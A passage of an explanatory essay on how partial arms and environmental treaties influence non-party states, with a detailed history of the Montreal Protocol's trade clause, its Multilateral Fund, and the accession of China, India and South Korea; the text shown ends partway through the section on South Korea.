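# How Partial Arms and Environmental Treaties Changed the Conduct of States Outside Them, and Whether AI Agreements Could Do the Same

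## What it means for a treaty to affect states outside it

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds only those that consent to it. Some treaties have nevertheless coincided with changes in the conduct of states that never consented, and some have drawn in states that at first refused. Scholars disagree about how much of this the treaties caused. The question matters most when the states most able to defeat an agreement's aim decline to join it. That could easily happen with an agreement on advanced artificial intelligence (AI), since only a few countries can build the most capable systems.

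Three treaties have a long enough record to study. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and restricts its members' trade in those chemicals with non-members. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits every nuclear explosion but has never become binding, because 44 named states must ratify it first and several have not. The Ottawa Convention of 1997, or Mine Ban Treaty, prohibits antipersonnel landmines, and the United States, Russia and China have not joined it.

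### How a state comes to be inside or outside

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) contains most of the rules on joining and leaving treaties. To join a large treaty, a state usually signs the text and later ratifies it, formally consenting to be bound. A state that did not sign can often join in a single step, called accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

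A treaty binds a state only once the state has consented and the treaty has entered into force, which happens on the date or under the conditions set in its text. The Vienna Convention itself, adopted in May 1969, did not enter into force until January 1980. A state withdraws under the treaty's own terms. If the treaty has no withdrawal clause, a state may leave only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right, and it must give at least twelve months' notice. Once the withdrawal takes effect, the state's duties under the treaty end, but any duties it has under other international law remain.

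A non-party is a state that has not consented to be bound by a treaty, including one that signed but never ratified it. A holdout is a non-party whose conduct matters greatly to the treaty's aim. The United States is a holdout from the landmine ban, but a non-party that has never owned a mine is not.

The basic rule, in Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, is that a treaty creates neither duties nor rights for an outside state without its consent. Consent to a duty must be express and in writing (Article 35), while consent to a right is presumed unless the state indicates otherwise (Article 36).

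There are two partial exceptions. Under Article 38, a treaty rule can come to bind outsiders as custom, meaning a rule that states generally follow because they believe the law requires it. The Vienna Convention is itself an example. The United States and India are outside it, but both recognise parts of it as binding on all states, according to the online encyclopedia entry *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. Custom is much harder to establish when the states whose practice counts most reject the rule openly.

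The other exception, in Article 18, concerns states that have signed. A signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, but it can end this duty by making clear that it does not intend to become a party. A state that has ratified owes the same duty until the treaty enters into force, provided that entry into force is not "unduly delayed". That condition casts doubt on the duty of states that have ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has been waiting to enter into force for thirty years. Until it does, the treaty legally has no parties, so any restraint it has produced came about without a binding ban.

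These rules still leave members considerable freedom to make staying outside a treaty less attractive. They can refuse to sell to an outsider, or pay it to join, without placing any legal duty on it. Other treaties limit these options. For instance, if a member and an outsider both belong to an earlier trade agreement, that agreement governs relations between the two (Article 30), and a ban on trade with non-parties may conflict with it.

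### Why states stay out, and what might move them

States outside a treaty can gain from it in two ways. They share the benefits of members' restraint, and they may pick up business that members have given up. Suppose nine of the ten households on a street agree to stop burning garden waste. If the tenth enjoys the cleaner air but keeps its bonfire, it is free riding. If the other households' gardeners then take the clippings to the tenth garden and burn them there, that is leakage, and the air may end up no cleaner than before.

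Six mechanisms could have the opposite effect. If one of them operated in a particular case, the record should contain some evidence of it.

| Mechanism | How it could move an outsider | Trace it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Trade restriction | Members limit trade with non-parties in the controlled goods, or in products containing them, so staying out costs markets or supplies. | Outsiders that depend on members' markets move first, close to the date when the limits start, and their officials and firms cite lost trade. |
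| Side payment | Members offer money, technology or extra time in return for joining or complying. | The outsider bargains over the offer and joins once the terms are settled; its effort flags if the money stops. |
| Substitute | Another product or method does the same job at tolerable cost, so restraint becomes cheap. | Use falls inside and outside the treaty as the substitute improves, and persists where no substitute exists. |
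| Detection | Others can notice the forbidden act whether or not the actor has accepted inspection. | States give up the acts that rivals can observe and continue with those that rivals cannot. |
| Stigma | A shared judgment that the act is illegitimate makes it costly even for states that never agreed to forgo it. | Governments hide, deny or excuse the act, and forgo it in some cases where it would have been useful. |
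| Reciprocity | Each state holds back because it expects its rivals to resume if it does. | Governments tie their restraint to their rivals' conduct, and one state's resumption sets off others. |

The mechanisms overlap in practice. Detection, for example, does little unless somebody acts on the findings. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom 1996) gives the example of oil tankers. From 1954 to 1978 an international regime limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, with little success. Negotiators then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, and ports could turn away or detain a ship that lacked the right certificate. A day's detention cost an operator about $20,000, far more than a typical fine. The new rule was easier to check and carried a penalty large enough to matter to shipowners, and compliance became almost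 perfect.

### The problem of proof

When a state outside a treaty acts as the treaty requires, the simplest explanation is often that its government did not want to do anything else. This is obvious when a landlocked country outside a whaling treaty catches no whales, but the same explanation may apply in less obvious cases.

Downs and colleagues gave this doubt its best-known form, though they were writing about states that join treaties. A group of scholars, among them Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes and Oran Young, had found that states mostly keep their treaties and that punishment has little to do with it. Downs and colleagues replied that states choose which treaties to make. If governments sign up to what they already planned to do, a high rate of compliance shows very little. Similarly, a school orchestra that has lost three quarters of its rehearsals might make as few mistakes as another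 district's orchestra. That wouldn't show that rehearsals are useless, because the orchestra with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier pieces.

They proposed instead to measure a treaty's "depth of cooperation", meaning how far it requires governments to depart from what they would otherwise have done. Deep treaties are hard to sustain because, as a treaty gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the bargain. In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to hold them to a 5 percent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

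They thought that many celebrated agreements were shallow. The SALT II arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, for example, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 percent. They considered the Montreal Protocol shallow too, because most of the emissions cuts came before ratification and other researchers had found that polluters were ready to make them voluntarily. They wrote in the mid-1990s, before the protocol required developing countries to make any cuts, so their judgment doesn't establish what happened to the states that joined late.

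Selection works differently among states outside a treaty. Some stay out because the rule doesn't apply to anything they do, so their restraint is no evidence of the treaty's influence. Others stay out because the rule would make them give up a great deal. If one of these holdouts shows restraint anyway, that is stronger evidence than a member's restraint, because its refusal to join has already shown that it would rather remain free to act. This is a good reason to focus on holdouts and give little weight to the number of non-parties that behave well.

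Researchers later debated this problem using data on a commitment in the rules of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, compared a naive study of treaties to a drug trial in which patients decide whether to take the drug. Her data covered up to 133 IMF members between 1967 and 1997. Among countries that eventually signed, the share imposing restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent, and the fall began about four years before signature. After accounting for unobserved factors that might lead a state both to sign and to comply, she concluded that the commitment itself had little effect.

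Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, disputed both the statistics and the inference. They argued that a treaty can both screen and constrain, because governments that expect to comply are the ones that sign, and signing makes them try harder when compliance becomes painful. They paired countries that signed with countries that did not but had been similar over the previous four years, including in income, trade policy and record of restrictions. In the year after signature, the signatories were 24 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. The uncertainty is large, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4 to 43 points, and pairing cannot correct for unmeasured differences. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that treaties only screen states.

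One of their replies is that if a government improves its conduct so that it can sign a treaty, the improvement before signature is partly an effect of the treaty. The four-year drop that von Stein took as evidence against a treaty effect could therefore be an effect on states that had not yet joined. The two explanations cannot be told apart by timing alone, only with evidence of why the government acted, such as cabinet papers or the terms it bargained for.

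*International Conventions and Non-State Actors* (Gleditsch, Hug and colleagues, 2018) takes a similar approach to the landmine ban. It covers countries where Geneva Call, a non-governmental organisation, was asking armed groups to sign their own pledges against mines. Governments that had signed the Ottawa Convention were more likely to refrain from using mines, but the difference disappeared once the researchers modelled the decisions to sign. Peace Science Digest notes in its summary that a government's earlier non-use of mines may explain both its signature and its compliance. Among armed groups, a restraining effect of the pledge appeared only after the researchers made this correction. Selection can therefore hide an effect as well as create the appearance of one where none exists. The countries studied were war-torn and mines were in demand, so restraint was harder there and the results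 are a poor guide to governments at peace.

None of these methods transfers neatly to holdouts. A treaty may have only five or ten that matter, and no other state is similar enough to the United States or China to serve as a comparison. One can instead ask whether conduct changed when a mechanism began to operate, whether it also changed in similar activities that the treaty did not cover, and whether it reverted when the mechanism lapsed. Substitutes need particular care, since Downs and colleagues grant that shifts in technology, prices and ideas have done more for international cooperation than all efforts at enforcement and dispute settlement. A treaty deserves some credit for outsiders' adoption of a substitute if it created the market for it, but none if the substitute was coming anyway.

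### Three kinds of outcome

A state outside a treaty can respond to it in one of three ways. The first is to join it, by ratification or accession. Joining is the easiest response to observe and the most durable in law, but according to the selection argument, a state that joins may not have changed its conduct.

A state may also restrain itself without joining. Often its government declares a moratorium, a halt that it can end without breaking any treaty. This can serve the treaty's aim as well as membership would. A moratorium on nuclear tests, for example, leaves warheads untested just as a treaty ban does. But a later government can easily reverse the policy, and usually nobody has a right to inspect.

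An outsider may also carry on as before but change how it justifies itself. A government that once treated a weapon as ordinary equipment may start to say that it uses the weapon responsibly or only in special circumstances, or that its own model is not the kind that does the harm. These justifications may still matter. In *Norms without the great powers*, a study of the landmine ban, Bower argues that the treaty created a social standard that changed behaviour among non-parties, including the United States. E-International Relations' *Review* of his book on the subject describes a more mixed response. Some outsiders partly adapted to the ban and came to support a complete prohibition at some future date, while others promoted alternative rules that would limit the use of mines without abolishing them.

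A promise to give up mines eventually requires almost nothing of a government on the day it makes it. Critics at home and abroad may later hold the government to that promise, in which case the change in language comes before a change in conduct. But the government may also use the promise to put off changing its conduct. Only its later behaviour, especially in a war where mines would be useful, can show which it has done.

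## 1985–1989: The trade clause written into the Montreal Protocol

Of the three treaties, only the Montreal Protocol makes its members penalise states for staying outside. Members may not buy the controlled chemicals from non-parties and, since 1993, may not sell to them either. Many negotiators feared that the industry would move to wherever the limits did not apply, so in February 1987 they were already drafting a ban on imports from non-parties while still arguing over how deeply to cut the chemicals.

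### CFCs and the fear of relocation

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. They are cheap, non-toxic and non-flammable, and in the mid-1980s manufacturers used them to cool refrigerators, propel aerosol sprays, blow foam and clean circuit boards. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed that CFCs are stable enough to survive in the lower atmosphere and drift up to the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light breaks them apart, and the chlorine they release destroys ozone in a chain of reactions. The ozone layer absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation, so its loss means more skin cancer and cataracts. In *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich economies, put the increase in damaging radiation at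 1 to 2 percent for each 1 percent of ozone lost.

A tonne of CFCs does the same damage wherever it escapes, but a few economies used most of them. In 1986 the United States consumed 364,000 tonnes of CFCs and halons (related chemicals used in fire extinguishers), the European Community 343,000, Japan 135,000 and Russia 129,000, all weighted by the chemicals' power to destroy ozone. Together they consumed about 85 percent of the total for the twenty economies that the OECD lists. China used 46,600 tonnes and India 2,390, but these two countries had nearly 40 percent of the world's people, and most of their households had yet to buy a refrigerator.

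The United States banned CFCs in most aerosol sprays in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which committed them to research and cooperation but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and public alarm made the talks more urgent.

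The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) ran the negotiations, and concern about outsiders arose early. At the February 1987 session, according to UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987), most experts stressed the need to restrict imports from non-parties and to discourage capital and factories from moving out of the area the protocol covered. The chairman, Winfried Lang of Austria, warned that states outside the protocol might seek advantages over its members. Argentina's delegate argued that companies would have a reason to build plants in developing countries if the rules left those countries out.

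The United States and the European Community disagreed about what to limit and how fast, but both wanted to penalize countries that stayed out. In February the Community proposed a total ban on imports from non-parties. UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987) on the April session records that the American delegate asked for as many members as possible and for terms that would make it "unprofitable" to refuse a share of the responsibility.

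### What it took for the protocol to begin

Governments adopted the protocol in Montreal on 16 September 1987. It froze members' consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels from July 1989, then cut it to 80 percent of those levels from July 1993 and to 50 percent from July 1998. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could delay each step by ten years.

Under Article 16, the protocol could enter into force only after ratification by at least eleven states that together accounted for two thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986. The share of consumption was harder to reach than the number of states. The British Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) lists 29 states that had ratified by the end of 1988. The United States, Japan and the Soviet Union had joined by mid-November, but they accounted for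 only about 55 percent of 1986 consumption in the twenty economies that the OECD lists. The Community and seven of its member states joined on 16 December, and the protocol entered into force on 1 January 1989.

The consumption threshold gave the largest users a good deal of bargaining power, because the treaty could hardly take effect without them. It also protected countries that ratified early, since none would have to cut its own use, or its trade with outsiders, while most of the market carried on as before.

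### Article 4, clause by clause

Article 4 begins by requiring every member to ban imports of the controlled substances from non-parties within a year of entry into force, by 1 January 1990. The ban applied to five CFCs and three halons in bulk, so it covered a drum of CFCs but not the CFCs inside a finished refrigerator. In UNEP's *Proposed Trade Annex by the US Delegation* (1987), the American delegation had suggested counting anything more than 25 percent CFCs by weight or volume as a bulk shipment. The final text instead excludes manufactured products, apart from containers for transport or storage.

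The export ban in paragraph 2 was much narrower at first. From 1 January 1993, it prohibited only developing-country members from exporting to non-parties. Rich members, which included the largest producers, faced a milder rule in Article 3. The protocol limits a country's consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports, and from 1993 a member could no longer subtract its exports to non-parties. If it made 100 tonnes and sold 20 of them to a non-party, all 100 would count against its consumption limit. Later amendments removed the distinction, and the current text, on the UNEP treaty secretariat's page *Article 4*, bans exports to non-parties by every member.

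Paragraph 3 covers products that contain the substances. Members had three years to draw up a list, and those that did not object to it then had a year to ban imports of the listed products from non-parties. The list took effect in May 1992 and covered vehicle air conditioners, refrigerators, most aerosols, portable fire extinguishers, insulation boards and pre-polymers (ingredients for foam). Members later agreed to do the same for other chemicals they had added to the treaty, but they never drew up those lists. According to the OECD, the chemicals were due to be phased out before any product ban could begin, and the main producers had already joined.

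Paragraph 4 had the widest potential reach. It covered products made with CFCs but not containing them, which in the late 1980s could mean almost anything from electronics to flash-frozen food. The members had five years to decide whether a ban or restriction was feasible. In 1993 their technical panel advised against one. Nobody could detect CFCs in finished electronics that had been cleaned with them. A laboratory might find traces in other products, but the test would cost far more than the ozone benefit was worth. The members accepted the advice that year, so the clause never restricted any trade. Until then, an electronics exporter outside the treaty could not rule out losing its largest markets.

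Members also had to "discourage" exports to non-parties of technology for making or using the chemicals (paragraph 5) and refrain from providing new subsidies, credits, guarantees or insurance for exports that would help non-parties produce them (paragraph 6). Paragraph 7 exempts equipment for recycling or destroying the chemicals and for developing alternatives. Only the rule on subsidies and credit is firm, because a government can claim to have discouraged a technology sale that went ahead anyway.

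Paragraph 8 allows trade with a non-party if a meeting of the parties finds that the country fully complies with the limits in Article 2 and with Article 4 itself, and if the country has submitted data showing this. A non-party therefore has to cut its own consumption and apply the trade bans to other non-parties, so in practice it takes on most of a party's duties without getting a vote. Article 5 gives the ten-year delay for developing countries only to parties. On the face of the text, a developing country that wanted to keep trading as a non-party would have had to meet the rich countries' timetable.

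The members later added a paragraph 9, which defines a non-party separately for each substance. A state that ratified the original protocol but not a later amendment is a non-party for the chemicals that the amendment added. The article therefore remained in use after every state had joined the original treaty, which happened in 2009 according to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer and Montreal Protocol*. The WTO notes there that the clause became significant again with the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). HFCs replaced CFCs in many uses and do not harm ozone, but they warm the climate.

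### Whether world trade rules allowed it

Most of the negotiating states also belonged to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), whose rules the WTO now administers. Article I of the GATT requires a member to give every other member's goods the same treatment it gives those of its most favoured trading partner. Article XI forbids most outright bans on imports and exports. A rule that allows CFC imports from one GATT member but bans them from another appears to breach both articles.

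A sub-group on trade met during the February 1987 session. Its paper, UNEP's *Report of the Sub-Group on Trade Issues* (1987), provisionally concluded that Article XX would permit the discrimination as a measure to protect human, animal or plant life or health. The sub-group thought the exception for conserving exhaustible natural resources might apply too. In either case, the ban could not be arbitrary or unjustifiable. Several experts argued that there would be no discrimination if outsiders that met the protocol's limits could go on trading. The sub-group's draft already contained such an exemption, in square brackets to show that delegations had not agreed on it, and it became paragraph 8. The exemption thus has a legal purpose as well as a practical one, since it ties the penalty to what a country does with CFCs rather than to whether it has joined the protocol.

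GATT sent an observer to the Montreal conference but never ruled on the question. The Soviet Union had a different legal objection. According to the declarations in UNEP's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1987), it wanted the trade article to let members honour contracts and other commitments they had already made. The Soviet Union signed three months later without that change.

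The trade clause might have failed a later test under GATT. The OECD points out that GATT panels had refused to call a trade measure "necessary" for protecting health when a less restrictive alternative was reasonably available. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (de Anzizu, 2023), a brief for negotiators of a plastics treaty, advises that restrictions on trade with non-parties should mirror those between members, or they may look protectionist. The Montreal Protocol does not quite do that, because members could trade CFCs with one another as long as they kept within their consumption limits, while non-parties faced a ban.

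No state brought a case against the clause. By 1997 only 24 countries remained outside the protocol, with about 120 million people between them, and none was a significant producer or consumer of the chemicals. The lack of a dispute is therefore weak evidence that the clause was lawful. But it does show that a state with a plausible complaint may prefer to join, at least when almost every other state has joined.

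### How a trade ban can create a tipping threshold

The economist Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), explained how the trade clause could change states' incentives to join. Without the clause, each state would rather leave the cuts to others, however many have joined. The clause makes an outsider lose more trade each time another state joins, so once enough states are inside, the rest do better by joining too. Barrett treated the participation requirement as part of the same design because it assures each government that enough others will join. If the threat of lost trade brings every state in, the restrictions never have to be used.

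Suppose there are ten equal states, and that cutting CFCs costs a state 3 but gives every state, itself included, a benefit of 1. If no state cuts, each gets 0. If all ten cut, each gets 10 − 3 = 7, but if only nine cut, the tenth gets 9. Whatever the others do, cutting leaves a state 2 worse off, so none of them cuts.

A trade ban added to this example takes 0.5 from both states in every pair of a member and an outsider. If *k* other states are inside, a state that stays out gets *k* − 0.5*k*. If it joins, it gets (*k* + 1) − 3 − 0.5(9 − *k*), where the last term is its lost trade with the remaining outsiders. The gain from joining is therefore *k* − 6.5.

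| Other states inside | Payoff from staying out | Payoff from joining | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6.5 | −6.5 |
| 4 | 2 | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| 6 | 3 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 7 | 2.5 |

A state joins once seven others have. Two outcomes are therefore stable, one with every state inside the treaty and one with every state outside it. The trade ban alone does not bring in the first seven, but a participation requirement can. If the cuts and the ban take effect only after eight states have ratified, a government risks nothing by ratifying early.

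A side payment lowers the threshold. If a state receives 3 for joining, its gain becomes *k* − 3.5, and it joins once four others have. The payment can also be worthwhile for existing members. When a fifth state joins, each of the first four gains 1 from the extra cut and 0.5 from restored trade, so together they gain 6 for a payment of 3. The payment needed falls with each new member, and none is needed once seven states have joined.

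The example assumes equal states, but real ones differed most in how much the ban would hurt them. Suppose one of the ten has a home market so large that losing trade does it no harm. Its gain from joining is again −2, however many others have joined, and it will join only if it is paid to. This matches the OECD's account, which describes an "accelerator factor": each new member shrank the market left to outsiders. But the OECD also found that the ban was not enough for countries with large domestic economies that could make their own CFCs. Some of them joined only after the members agreed in 1990 to set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' costs.

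Early membership fits the same pattern. The OECD says that very few developing countries apart from Mexico joined before 1990, but the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's list has about twenty by November 1989, among them Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria, Thailand, Malaysia and Venezuela. Most used only small amounts of CFCs, and the ten-year delay meant that joining required little of them at first. China, India, South Korea and Brazil were not on the list. The early joiners are weak evidence that the trade clause worked, because almost none of them had CFCs to export and the ban on sales to outsiders was still more than three years away.

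### Whether members would carry out the ban

The threat has an obvious weakness: carrying it out also hurts the members. With nine states inside and one outside, each member gets 5.5 if the ban is in force and 6 if the members quietly drop it. An outsider that expects them to drop it will stay out and get 9. Members are more tempted to drop the ban when there are fewer of them. With five members and five outsiders, the ban lowers each member's payoff by 2.5 and leaves it worse off than if there had been no treaty.

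Members may still carry out the ban. If a year of it brings the last outsider in, each member loses 0.5 once and then gets 7 a year instead of 6. Members also have more reason to ban trade if there is leakage, meaning that open trade would let the outsider's factories replace the production members had given up. The ban then protects the benefit of their cuts and shields their own companies from cheap imports. The ban was also a treaty obligation with a set date, so a government that wanted to keep trading would have had to break its commitment to the other members.

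Judging by the clauses, negotiators knew which bans their countries could afford to enforce. The ban on bulk imports came first and cost members little, since they were already reducing their use of CFCs and their own producers could supply what they still needed. The protocol initially let rich members keep exporting CFCs to outsiders, which earned them money. The two product clauses would have disrupted far more trade, and both depended on a later decision and let any member opt out by objecting. Members later enforced the cheaper clause and gave up the other. Few large outsiders were left by then, so nobody learned whether members would have kept up an expensive ban against a major economy.

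### Producers and substitutes

A rival explanation is that the protocol succeeded because the leading CFC producer stood to profit from substitutes, and that the trade clause was of secondary importance. DuPont, the American company that was the world's largest CFC maker, announced in October 1986 that substitutes for the main CFCs could be on the market in volume within about five years, given the right incentives. In February 1987 the American delegate contrasted his country's chemical industry, which was willing to develop substitutes and support controls, with governments that had brought industry representatives on their delegations. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argued that DuPont supported international limits because they promised a profitable market for its new products. Downs and colleagues held a similar view, that the protocol was shallow because polluters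 were ready to cut.

There is good evidence that producers' interests shaped the text. A substitute that costs more than CFCs cannot win customers while CFCs remain legal, so DuPont's condition about incentives amounted to asking for regulation. An international rule would also bind DuPont's foreign competitors, which an American law could not. The original export rules also look like a concession to producers. From 1993, developing-country members could not sell to non-parties at all, while companies in rich countries could if their governments counted the sales against the national limit.

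But the companies that bought CFCs had much more at stake than those that made them. American producers sold just over $500 million worth a year, while equipment worth more than $128 billion depended on the chemicals. The industries that used CFCs were mostly wrong when they insisted that no acceptable alternative existed and that any change would be slow and costly. Texas Instruments redesigned its production so that circuit boards needed less cleaning and saved over $300,000 a year. A Canadian manufacturer blew foam with water and undercut its competitors. American case studies cited by the OECD found that many industries gave up CFCs faster, more cheaply or with greater environmental benefit than forecast.

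DuPont did not foresee this either. In 1989 it expected the related chemicals HCFCs and HFCs to replace 39 percent of CFC use by 2000, and products without fluorocarbons to replace 32 percent. Four years later, according to OECD figures, the share for HCFCs and HFCs had fallen to 26 percent and the share for products without fluorocarbons had risen to 49. (The later figures add up to slightly more than 100, so they are approximate.) The market that might have made regulation attractive to DuPont turned out to be much smaller than it had expected. This doesn't refute the argument from profit, because the company's position in 1986 has to be explained by what it expected at the time. But it does suggest that the treaty's deadlines helped bring out cheap substitutes, which then made it easier for other governments to join later.

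Industry interest also explains some countries' participation much better than others'. It fits the United States, whose companies led in developing substitutes. Japan's delegate was less comfortable with that lead, and in April 1987 he asked for a system to share information about substitutes among all members so that no country could monopolise it. Manufacturers in a country that had neither DuPont's patents nor a large home market had little to gain from a worldwide switch to chemicals they would have to buy or license from abroad. If such a country joined, its industry's hope of profiting from substitutes is unlikely to be the reason.

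## 1990–2026: How China, India, South Korea and Taiwan came under the ozone rules

China's Ministry of Chemical Industry saw substitutes for CFCs as a threat because it expected to have to import them and worried that CFC factories would close soon after opening. China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and joined in the early 1990s, after its members had agreed to pay developing countries' costs. South Korea joined at about the same time, but it had more to lose from trade restrictions than China and India did, and less to gain from the money. Taiwan could not join, because most governments do not recognise it as a state, but it adopted similar limits.

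### The objections of 1987

China and India argued that rich countries had caused most of the damage and should bear most of the cost. They said poor countries had more pressing problems, such as poverty and disease. The 1987 text gave poor countries a ten-year delay and a promise to "facilitate" aid and access to technology, but it didn't specify an amount of aid or create a body to distribute it.

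China and India's low consumption strengthened their bargaining position because it left so much room for growth. In 1986 China used about 44 grams of the controlled chemicals per person and India about 3 grams, while countries could consume up to 300 grams per person and still qualify for the ten-year delay. If both had reached that ceiling with their 1986 populations, they would have used about 560,000 tonnes a year. The Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) puts world consumption in 1986 at 1.17 million tonnes. The two countries would therefore have used nearly half that amount, enough to cancel out the cuts the 1987 text required of rich countries.

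### What the London meeting offered

The members met in London from 27 to 29 June 1990 and tightened the treaty. Rich members now had to give up CFCs entirely by 2000 instead of halving their use, and developing members had until 2010. In return, the London Amendment created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the "agreed incremental costs" of complying. For example, the Fund can pay for new equipment that lets a refrigerator factory work without CFCs, but not for the factory's ordinary expenses.

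The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference for the Interim Multilateral Fund* (1990) set the initial size at $160 million over three years, with up to $80 million more "when more countries become Parties". They do not name the countries, but the OECD says the extra money was for the accession of China and India. The timing supports this. China acceded on 14 June 1991, and at a meeting that ended a week later, the members raised the Fund by $40 million, half of the extra amount allowed.

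Rich members promised to transfer technology under "fair and most favourable" conditions. This was a partial concession, because developing countries had wanted preferential, non-commercial terms and companies could still charge for their patents.

Other changes gave developing countries more control over the bargain. The amended Article 5 acknowledges that their capacity to comply will depend on the money and technology they receive. If a country cannot meet its limits because this aid has fallen short, it can notify the secretariat, and the other members may not start non-compliance proceedings against it until they have considered the matter. Under the 1987 text, a two-thirds majority could tighten the limits if it represented at least half of the members' consumption, which favoured rich countries. After London, it also needed a majority of the developing members and a majority of the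 rest.

The money also gave members leverage, because they could withhold it. Mauritania had persistently failed to report its baseline consumption. Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol’s Non-Compliance Procedure*, recounts that a committee recommended ending the country's Article 5 status, on which its funding depended, and that the data arrived within days.

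The table shows when the three Asian countries joined, with Brazil for comparison. Consumption is in tonnes, weighted by each chemical's power to destroy ozone.

| Country | Joined the protocol | Joined the London Amendment | Consumption in 1986 | Consumption in 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 19 March 1990 | 1 October 1992 | 11,300 | 7,780 |
| China | 14 June 1991 | 14 June 1991 | 46,600 | 90,900 |
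| South Korea | 27 February 1992 | 10 December 1992 | 11,500 | 13,100 |
| India | 19 June 1992 | 19 June 1992 | 2,390 | 7,000 |

Brazil joined three months before the London meeting, so at least one large developing country did not wait for the Fund. But members had already agreed in Helsinki in May 1989 to work on a funding mechanism, and Brazil may have expected one.

### China

China's government was divided over whether to join the Montreal Protocol. The State Planning Commission opposed joining because it thought the country lacked the money and technology to replace CFCs and feared slower growth. The Ministry of Light Industry, which supervised refrigerator makers, supported it because refrigerators made with CFCs could not be sold to members unless China joined. This account comes from *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2003) by Zhao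 and Ortolano, who interviewed officials in Beijing in 1997.

In 1987 the State Council, China's cabinet, asked the environmental agency to coordinate a study of the costs and benefits of joining. The ministries involved worried most about Article 4, which restricted trade with non-parties, but they agreed that China would not sign until the treaty guaranteed financial and technical aid. At the Helsinki meeting in 1989 the Chinese delegation proposed an international fund, and China and India lobbied for it together. China joined the treaty a year after the London meeting agreed to create the fund.

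Zhao and Ortolano call the Fund the "dominant incentive", which fits the sequence of events. China named a price, bargained over it and joined once members had met it. The interviews may overstate the Fund's importance, however, because by 1997 several of the agencies concerned were running or seeking projects it paid for, which gave their officials reason to remember it as decisive.

The same study suggests that the trade clause mattered more than this verdict implies. The clause gave one Chinese ministry a reason to argue for joining before any money was on offer. China also imported 40 percent of the CFCs it consumed in 1991. From January 1993 the amended Article 4 barred all members from selling CFCs to non-members, so China would have lost much of that supply by staying out, just as its refrigerator industry was growing fast. The threat would have weakened later, because new Chinese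 plants had reduced the import share to 5 percent by 1997. It seems that the trade clause made it hard for China to stay out in the early 1990s, while the Fund determined the terms on which it joined.

Joining did not immediately lead to cuts. China's consumption almost doubled between 1986 and 1994, as the ten-year delay allowed, and by 1996 it was the world's largest producer and consumer of the chemicals. It missed its own voluntary targets for 1996, changed its policies and then met the first binding limit, a freeze on CFCs in 1999. Chinese officials pushed to phase out the chemicals ahead of the deadlines partly because they feared that donors would lose interest, and in December 1994 the Fund was indeed nearly $10 million short of what eligible projects needed.

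China delayed accepting controls on chemicals for which it had no substitute. In 1992 members adopted the Copenhagen Amendment, which extended the controls to methyl bromide, a pesticide that Chinese farmers used widely. China had still not ratified it nearly a decade later, when Zhao and Ortolano wrote. The environmental agency wanted to ratify, but the agriculture ministry and the state tobacco monopoly feared that their crops would suffer. China needed aid to test alternatives in its own soils and climate before it decided, but it could not get more of that aid until it ratified.

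### India

India's reasons for joining are less well documented, but the available evidence points to money. The OECD reports that India, like China, made its participation conditional on adequate finance. By February 1990, four months before the London meeting, consultants at Touche Ross had estimated what compliance would cost India. India joined in June 1992 and on the same day accepted the amendment that created the Fund.

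Trade restrictions probably mattered less. India's economy was still fairly closed in the late 1980s, and the country used few CFCs. India joined about six months before the ban on exports to outsiders took effect, so the ban may have influenced when it joined. But a wish to avoid the ban would not explain why India campaigned for a fund.

### South Korea

South Korea is the best evidence that the trade clause had an effect. Its electronics industry, which cleaned circuit boards with CFCs, exported $13.5 billion worth of goods in 1989, much of it to the United States and Europe. The clause on products made with CFCs threatened those sales. By comparison, the Fund's budget for its first three years was $240 million, less than 2 percent of the industry's 1989 exports.

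South Korea could get CFCs without joining the Montreal Protocol. Its own factories met 36 percent of its consumption in 1989 and 52 percent in 1990, and the OECD thought it could probably have become self-sufficient. Early estimates of the cost of giving up CFCs were far higher than what the Fund was likely to pay. South Korea could not count on that money either, because it used about 280 grams of CFCs per person in 1986, just under the limit above which a country lost both the ten-year delay and the funding.

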